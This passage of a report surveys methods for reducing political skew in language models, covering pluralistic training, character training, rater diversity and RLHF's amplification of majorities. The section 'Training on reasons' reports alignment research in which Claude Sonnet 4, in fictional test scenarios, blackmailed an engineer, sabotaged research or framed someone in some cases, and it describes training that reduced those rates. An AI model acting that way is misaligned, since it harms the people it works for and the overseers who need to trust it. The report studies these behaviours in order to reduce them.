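Other methods produce a range of perspectives without hand-collected answers. Modular Pluralism, a 2024 method, trains each of several smaller models on a different community's text. These models generate comments on a question, and another model combines the comments into one answer. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead uses RLHF to train a single small model to present several perspectives by itself. This avoids running many models for each question, but the designer still has to decide which perspectives to reward.

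Methods for adapting a model to a perspective include reward models tailored to individual users and Group Preference Optimization, which learns a group's preferences from a few examples (*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, 2026). Matching a population is harder to combine with ordinary post-training. Sorensen and colleagues present evidence that standard methods make a model's answers less like a population's, and Xiao and colleagues' correction to the RLHF objective addresses this problem.

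### Rewarding character traits

Since early 2024, Anthropic has trained Claude on written descriptions of its character traits. During reinforcement learning, Claude earns a higher reward for answers that match these traits more closely. One trait is to discuss politics so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal. Another is to respect traditional values and institutions alongside progressive viewpoints. A third is to avoid personal opinions on subjects such as abortion, gun control and immigration.

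Some of these traits could conflict with Anthropic's other aims. One is that Claude doesn't generate rhetoric that could "unduly alter people's political views", but Claude is also supposed to make the best case for most viewpoints on request, and a good case is persuasive. Another is that it isn't Claude's place to push people to challenge their perspectives. That could prevent lecturing, but it could also discourage Claude from correcting a user who is wrong, although the same trait calls for objective data.

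The effect of character training on skew is unknown. Anthropic reports high scores for even-handedness and refusal rates of 3% to 5%, but only for finished models that also had a system prompt telling them to be even-handed. To isolate the effect, Anthropic would have to compare two versions of Claude that differ only in whether they had this training. OpenAI similarly reports a 30% reduction in bias but doesn't explain which changes to GPT-5 produced it.

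In the *Washington Post*'s audit, Claude Opus 4.8 often presented only one side, which gives some reason to doubt how well the training works, though its answers might have been more one-sided without it.

### Training on reasons

Showing a model the right behavior may work better when developers also explain the reasons for it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Anthropic on a problem unrelated to politics. It put Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where the model could achieve a goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The model used such means in 22% of cases.

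Researchers first fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 examples in which an AI resisted a similar temptation, but the model still gave in 15% of the time. They then created new examples by instructing the model to think carefully about ethics, and deleted the instruction before training. The behavior in these examples was just as acceptable as before, but the answers more often explained the values behind it. Training on them cut the rate to about 3%, and roughly tripling the amount of data cut it to about 1%.

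A very different dataset worked as well with 1/28 as much text. In its examples, the *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives thoughtful advice. The key step was having Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution more closely. Without that step, the rate was 19%, hardly better than with no training.

Training on the advice dataset also generalized better to new situations. Training on temptations resembling the test improved test scores but not results on separate audits of Claude's behavior. The model trained on advice did best on those audits. In further experiments, the researchers trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AI systems that behave well, which lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

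These results don't prove that the reasons made the difference, because rewriting an answer can also improve it in other ways. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully explain why their methods work, and they didn't measure political opinions. The equivalent for politics would be examples that explain why the model is presenting several views, for instance because the question depends on values about which reasonable people disagree. A developer could train on examples about immigration and taxes, then check whether the model also became more balanced on gun control.

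Politics will probably be harder. Almost everybody agrees that blackmail is wrong, so the model only has to apply a principle it already knows. To be balanced about politics, it also has to recognize which questions are open and which views are reasonable, and its existing leanings could distort that judgment.

Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, is less optimistic about alignment training in general. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey wrote that such training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' results, which also showed narrow effects from the obvious kind of training. But it is a reason not to assume that a trait such as "discuss politics fairly" will carry over to every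 topic, language and task.

Some fixes also appear to hold up in new settings. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 devised training methods to reduce ten problems, including sycophancy and deception. The best methods greatly reduced each problem while largely preserving the model's general abilities. The improvements held on a benchmark the agents had not used, in long conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents' methods also outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers who each had up to eight hours.

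The agents could improve their methods by trial and error because each problem had public benchmarks that defined success. This approach is therefore promising for sycophancy, but less suited to political skew, because existing tests use different definitions of bias.

### Adjusting a model while people use it

Developers can also change a model's answers without retraining it, most simply with a system prompt. Anthropic regularly updates Claude's system prompt and says that it can make a substantial difference but isn't foolproof. Fisher and colleagues point out that such instructions often fail when the bias is implicit or the user's language is coded. Bladon and Bent found that instructing Qwen to be as neutral as possible removed only about half of its preference for China.

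An instruction can cover every topic at once, which training examples can't, but it works only if the model applies it wherever it is relevant. A chatbot told to give no political opinions might decline to give one when a user asks about immigration policy, yet still reveal a leaning in a short story about a border town.

Steering changes a model's internal activity. Tam used it to push a Llama model's text to the left or right, with mixed success. Using the method to reduce skew would also require a different push for each subject, because a model can have a strong political lean on environmental questions and almost none on migration. A single push large enough to offset the lean on the environment could make the model's answers on migration lean the opposite way.

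Another option is to leave the answer unchanged and attach a label that describes its slant. This preserves the user's access to the information, but Fisher and colleagues warn that a biased answer can still influence people who have read the label. A model that labels its own answer may also miss the leanings that shaped it, and in early 2025 Fisher and colleagues knew of no separate classifier designed to detect political bias.

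## Does more diverse data solve the problem?

If the text and ratings behind a model lean one way, there is a strong case for collecting both from a wider range of people. Small groups supplied most of the ratings behind some early assistants, so their tastes may have influenced answers that millions read. Changing the data can also work, since Liu and colleagues rebalanced lopsided models with SFT on roughly even data. If a representative group supplies the ratings, a company doesn't have to decide by itself whose opinions count.

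Most of the evidence on diversifying data is about raters. Adding another English web corpus to pretraining would probably change little, since the corpora Ceron and colleagues compared contain similar stances.

### What PRISM's raters disagreed about

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), which supplied Bhatia and colleagues' test questions, contains conversations between 1,500 people born in 75 countries and 21 language models. The British and American samples roughly matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity. The researchers asked each person for six conversations: two about anything, two about something that reflected their values, and two about a subject that divides people where they live. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the person rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", with no guidelines about what makes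 an answer good.

Participants largely agreed that answers should be factual, fluent and helpful, rating the importance of these qualities at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average. They were much more divided on how important it is for a model to reflect their values, which they rated at 54 on average. Their favorite models also differed by region. A Mistral model ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall, and a Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia. But random groups of 100 people also produced noticeably different rankings, so some of the regional differences may be due to chance.

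The strongest support for diversity comes from a simulation by Kirk and colleagues. They let a sample of participants choose the model they rated highest on average, then measured how well it suited everyone else. Smaller samples were more likely to choose a worse model. Samples of 100 men tended to choose models that suited other people less well. Compared with representative samples, samples of 100 white people in the United States chose models that the population as a whole liked slightly more but non-white participants liked less.

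No model satisfied everyone. Even the most popular one in the American sample won only 45% of the comparisons it was in. People also respond to length and formatting, so its losses don't necessarily reflect objections to its values. They gave lower scores to refusals and, to a lesser extent, to phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions". More diverse raters would therefore not necessarily make a model more neutral.

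PRISM's participants were still disproportionately white, Western and educated, and all of them spoke English. The simulation only chose among existing models, so it doesn't show what a model would learn from the participants' ratings.

### Varied raters, similar answers

Raters can only choose among the answers they see. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) argues that these answers are usually too similar to teach a model varied values. In the paper's example, a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If all the answers are secular, believers' choices can't show that they wanted a religious one.

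The researchers, most of them at Meta, first compared how much people's preferences vary with how much models' answers vary. The polling company YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample of 3,000 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for story ideas, and chose one of four answers to each. Two expressed opposite values, one was balanced, and one was the default answer from Llama 3.3 70B.

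Most of the prompts used one of two value scales from research on the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority, to secular-rational ones, such as reason and individual choice. The second runs from survival values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which emphasize autonomy and diversity.

In every country, people's choices were spread widely over both scales. When 21 models wrote their own answers to the same prompts in English, almost all of their average scores were on the secular-rational and self-expression sides. Only 41% of people had scores in the range that the models covered, and even that overstates the overlap because it includes people whose scores were more secular-rational or self-expressive than any model's.

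The 41% excludes all cases in which someone chose Llama's default answer, which Americans did 61% of the time and Indians 35%. The researchers reasonably left these out because the default usually expressed the same values as one of the other answers, so including it gave that side two chances to be chosen. But the default's popularity suggests that many people are content with an ordinary model's answer to an everyday request. When the researchers included these choices, scores moved toward self-expression, though a sizeable share of people in each country remained on the survival side.

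Raters' values varied within countries but differed little between them. Recruiting raters from more countries may therefore add less variety in values than one would expect. The researchers suspect the differences between countries were small because their prompts weren't political, so responses to questions about immigration might differ more.

### Deliberately different answers

Developers usually produce answers for raters by sampling one or more models repeatedly. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four answers from a model independently, the set included a traditional answer only 15% of the time and a survival answer 30% of the time, on average across the models. When they instead asked a model to write all four answers together and make them "represent diverse values", the figures rose to 60% and 53%. They call this method negatively correlated sampling, because one answer of a given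 kind makes another of that kind less likely. The models could evidently write traditional answers but rarely did so by default.

The researchers combined PRISM's prompts with three sets of answers to test whether the variety of answers affects what a model can learn. GPT-4o chose the preferred answers, always favoring the same value. The researchers then adapted two Llama models to these choices using SFT, DPO, GRPO or examples in the prompt. GPT-4o judged how often an adapted model's answers expressed the value more strongly than the original model's. The table shows this win rate for the smaller Llama model after SFT and DPO, where 50% means no change.

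| Value | Ordinary answers from one model | PRISM's answers from 21 models | Deliberately different answers from one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |

The researchers summarize the fine-tuning results as a rise from close to chance to around 70% to 90%. This is roughly right, but training on ordinary answers sometimes did better than chance, and results for secular-rational values reached only 55% to 70% even with deliberately different answers. This may be because the original models were already so secular that there was little room for change. In almost every comparison, training on one model's deliberately different answers improved results more than training on the ordinary answers of 21 models.

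GPT-4o both chose the training answers and judged the results. The models learned little from ordinary answers even though GPT-4o was a far more consistent rater than any group of people, which makes the failures convincing. The successes are less convincing, because a model could have learned GPT-4o's idea of traditional values instead of what traditional people want. The researchers also taught only one value at a time, so although their results show that a model can learn an uncommon preference from varied answers, a model trained on many people's conflicting choices might not represent them all.

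They used the method to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Recruiting a representative group was difficult. Many people over 55 needed help by video call, and 69% of the Indian raters were men. The researchers therefore selected subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but not by politics. In the American subset, 34% of raters described themselves as left-leaning and about 15% as right-leaning. The researchers also instructed the model that drafted the pre-written prompts to avoid politics. Even a dataset designed to capture diverse values can therefore have politically unbalanced raters and contain little about political questions.

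### Who rates, and what developers do with the ratings

Training copies of the same model on different groups' ratings is a more direct way to find out how much raters matter. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment of this kind with 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. They rated a model's answers to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. When several people rated the same answer, their ratings differed 85% of the time.

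The researchers ran four experiments, each on seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They varied the raters' demographic group, the number of points on the rating scale, the handling of disagreement, and the training method. GPT-4o-mini then scored the models' answers. The table lists the main differences. From the fourth row on, each difference is one reported effect minus another.

| Comparison | Difference in score |
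|---|---|
| Liberal instead of conservative raters | +0.049 emotional awareness |
| White instead of Black raters | +0.046 emotional awareness |
| Female instead of male raters | −0.035 toxicity |
| Five-point scale instead of two-point | −0.044 toxicity |
| All ratings instead of a majority vote | −0.084 toxicity |
| All ratings instead of only unanimous ones | −0.203 toxicity |
| DPO instead of GRPO | −0.139 toxicity, +0.055 emotional awareness |

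Ali and colleagues conclude that technical choices had stronger effects than the raters' demographics. This is true of the training method and the handling of disagreement, but doubtful for the rating scale. They report that the five-point scale was 22% more effective than the two-point one, but the underlying difference of 0.044 is about as large as the effect of changing the raters.

Differences in the amount of data may explain some of the technical effects. Keeping only unanimous ratings would leave roughly 260 of the 1,761 answers, and the two-point scale discards neutral ratings. But quantity can't explain why training on the average rating for each answer cut toxicity by 0.229, while training on one person's rating cut it by only 0.146, since both methods leave one rating per answer.

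Keeping every rating cut toxicity by 0.242, and averaging the ratings did almost as well. The damage therefore seems to come from discarding minority ratings. Averaging may be harmless for a quality like toxicity, which is a matter of degree, but it makes less sense for stances on immigration, because the midpoint between two opposing positions may be one that nobody holds.

The group effects are also hard to interpret. Conservative and Black participants rated the answers as more emotionally aware than liberal and white participants did, yet the models trained on their ratings scored lower on emotional awareness. Their higher ratings may have given the models less to learn from. Alternatively, GPT-4o-mini's scoring of emotional awareness may be closer to the liberal and white participants' judgments, in which case a lower score doesn't mean that a model suited its own raters less.

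Unlike the earlier experiments on opinions in post-training data, this one used real raters with known politics. But it didn't measure the models' political opinions, so it's still unknown whether conservative raters make a model more conservative.

### Disagreement lost in merging

Developers can keep every rating only if several people rate the same answers, which often doesn't happen. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) points out that major public preference datasets have either one rater per example or a single merged label. It cites research on two datasets with several raters per example, in which raters disagreed on more than 30% of the examples. Fewer than a quarter of those disagreements were plain errors.

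Merging can also hide agreement that more than one answer is acceptable. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Malaysia's independence, which can be dated to 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya joined with other territories to form Malaysia. For each of 107 prompts, three people from a group of 20 Malaysians judged three answers and could accept as many as they liked. For 79% of the prompts, at least two of them accepted more than one answer, so choosing a single winner would discard an answer that a majority found acceptable.

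The 79% figure mostly reflects how readily participants accepted answers. They accepted 65% of all answers, and if they had accepted that share at random, about 80% of the prompts would have had several answers with majority support. The participants' written reasons are better evidence of distinct perspectives, since some appealed to local or cultural considerations.

Xu and colleagues recommend that developers publish each rater's choices, which one of the two datasets, HelpSteer2, now includes. This preserves the disagreement in the data, but a standard reward model still combines the choices into a single ranking, in effect by Borda count.

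### What demographic labels can predict

Developers could avoid merging by modeling groups of raters separately, using labels such as age and gender. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested how well such labels predict individuals' ratings. They trained Llama 3 8B on 147,297 ratings in which 2,614 Americans judged texts for qualities such as politeness and offensiveness. Adding each rater's age, gender, race and education improved predictions for people whose other ratings were in the training data. Adding an ID number for each rater improved them much more and helped the model predict how much raters would disagree.

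For people the model had never encountered, neither the labels nor the ID numbers made a noticeable difference. The labels had mostly worked by identifying individual raters. They helped when a person's combination of age, gender, race and education was unique, but did not consistently help when many raters shared it.

Demographic labels are more useful for predicting average ratings than individual ones. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that no single trait explained more than 6.2% of the variation in how people rated the same text. Two people from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two people from different groups. Yet adding the raters' demographic details to the models' prompts reduced the average squared error in predicting all raters' overall judgment of a text from 0.191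 to about 0.13. Individual differences mostly cancel out in an average, while a group's small shared tendency remains.

Political party may predict opinions on immigration better than age or gender predicts offense. In Gallup's 2026 poll, 48% of Republicans and 19% of Democrats wanted less immigration. But even in a population split evenly between Republicans and Democrats, party would explain just 9% of the variation in answers, and a model that assumed every Republican wanted less immigration would be wrong about more than half of them.

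Like Group Preference Optimization, PAL represents groups or individuals separately. It learns personalized reward models, according to *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026). *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) describes a method that generates several perspectives within each group instead of reducing the group to one viewpoint. A developer must still decide how much weight to give each group.

Modeling groups of people could help a language model match a population's opinions, where errors about individuals matter less. But adapting to a single user requires that user's own ratings, because Orlikowski and colleagues found that what their model learned did not carry over to new people. Adapting to one user could also encourage sycophancy, since a reward model trained on one person's choices may reward answers that match what that person already believes.

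### Views that few people have written down

Asking a model for deliberately different answers works only for views it can already express well. The model may write a weak or stereotyped version of a view that rarely appears in its training text, and raters who hold that view might reject the answer.

Using more languages could help. Zhang and colleagues found that some models gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers in Hindi than in English. They suggest generating answers in one language and translating them into another, but they haven't tested this. The benefit may be limited. Earlier research summarized by Chua and colleagues found that models can give answers typical of English-speaking cultures even in other languages, and that RLHF can strengthen this tendency.

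The available ratings have a similar gap. PRISM recruited only English speakers, and Community Alignment required some English even from people who rated answers in Hindi, because its instructions were in English. Neither dataset includes people who speak no English, whose views are probably among the rarest in the mostly English text that models learn from.

Another remedy is to let people write the missing answers. Zhang and colleagues ran a pilot study with about 200 people per country, who could describe the answer they wanted if none of the options suited them. The researchers used the results to choose which values to study, not to train a model, so the effect on a model's opinions is unknown.

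Better ratings may also not make up for gaps in pretraining. Xu and colleagues think pretraining text probably influences a model's ideological tendencies more than preference data does. This is uncertain for common political topics, since Bhatia and colleagues easily changed models' stances with supervised fine-tuning. It is more plausible for views that are rare in every stage of training.

### Representative ratings and small majorities

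Even with varied answers and a perfectly representative group of raters, RLHF could still turn a modest majority into near-unanimity. The table uses the formula for RLHF's ideal solution to show how often the trained model gives the majority's answer if the starting model is evenly split between two answers. It compares a narrow group of raters, who mostly agree, with a broader group, who are more divided.

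| Raters who prefer the answer | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (narrow group) | 90% | 99% | over 99% |
| 60% (broad group) | 60% | 69% | 98% |

Broadening the group makes a large difference when the penalty for moving away from the starting model is strong, but almost none when it is weak. Liu and colleagues' experiments suggest that real training can amplify majorities too.

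The remedies for this problem change the training method instead of the raters. Xiao and colleagues correct the RLHF objective, but they did not test the correction on political stances. Xu and colleagues point to MaxMin-RLHF, which optimizes for the group the model serves worst instead of for the average. This could prevent the kind of loss that PRISM's non-white participants suffered in the simulation, but only for groups the developer can identify.

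### Which problems diverse data fixes

Diverse data is a good remedy for a small or unrepresentative group of raters, and PRISM gives direct evidence that such a group can choose a model that suits other people less well. Diverse data can also teach a model values it rarely expresses by default, if the answers raters compare differ in those values. Varying the answers is probably the better first step because it takes only one instruction to one model. Recruiting thousands of people is expensive, and Community Alignment still had twice as many American raters on the left as on the right.

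More data of the same kind won't stop a reward model from merging people's views, or RLHF from exaggerating the size of a majority. To fix those problems, developers have to change how they train models. More diverse data also can't settle whether a model should match public opinion or follow the evidence when the two conflict.
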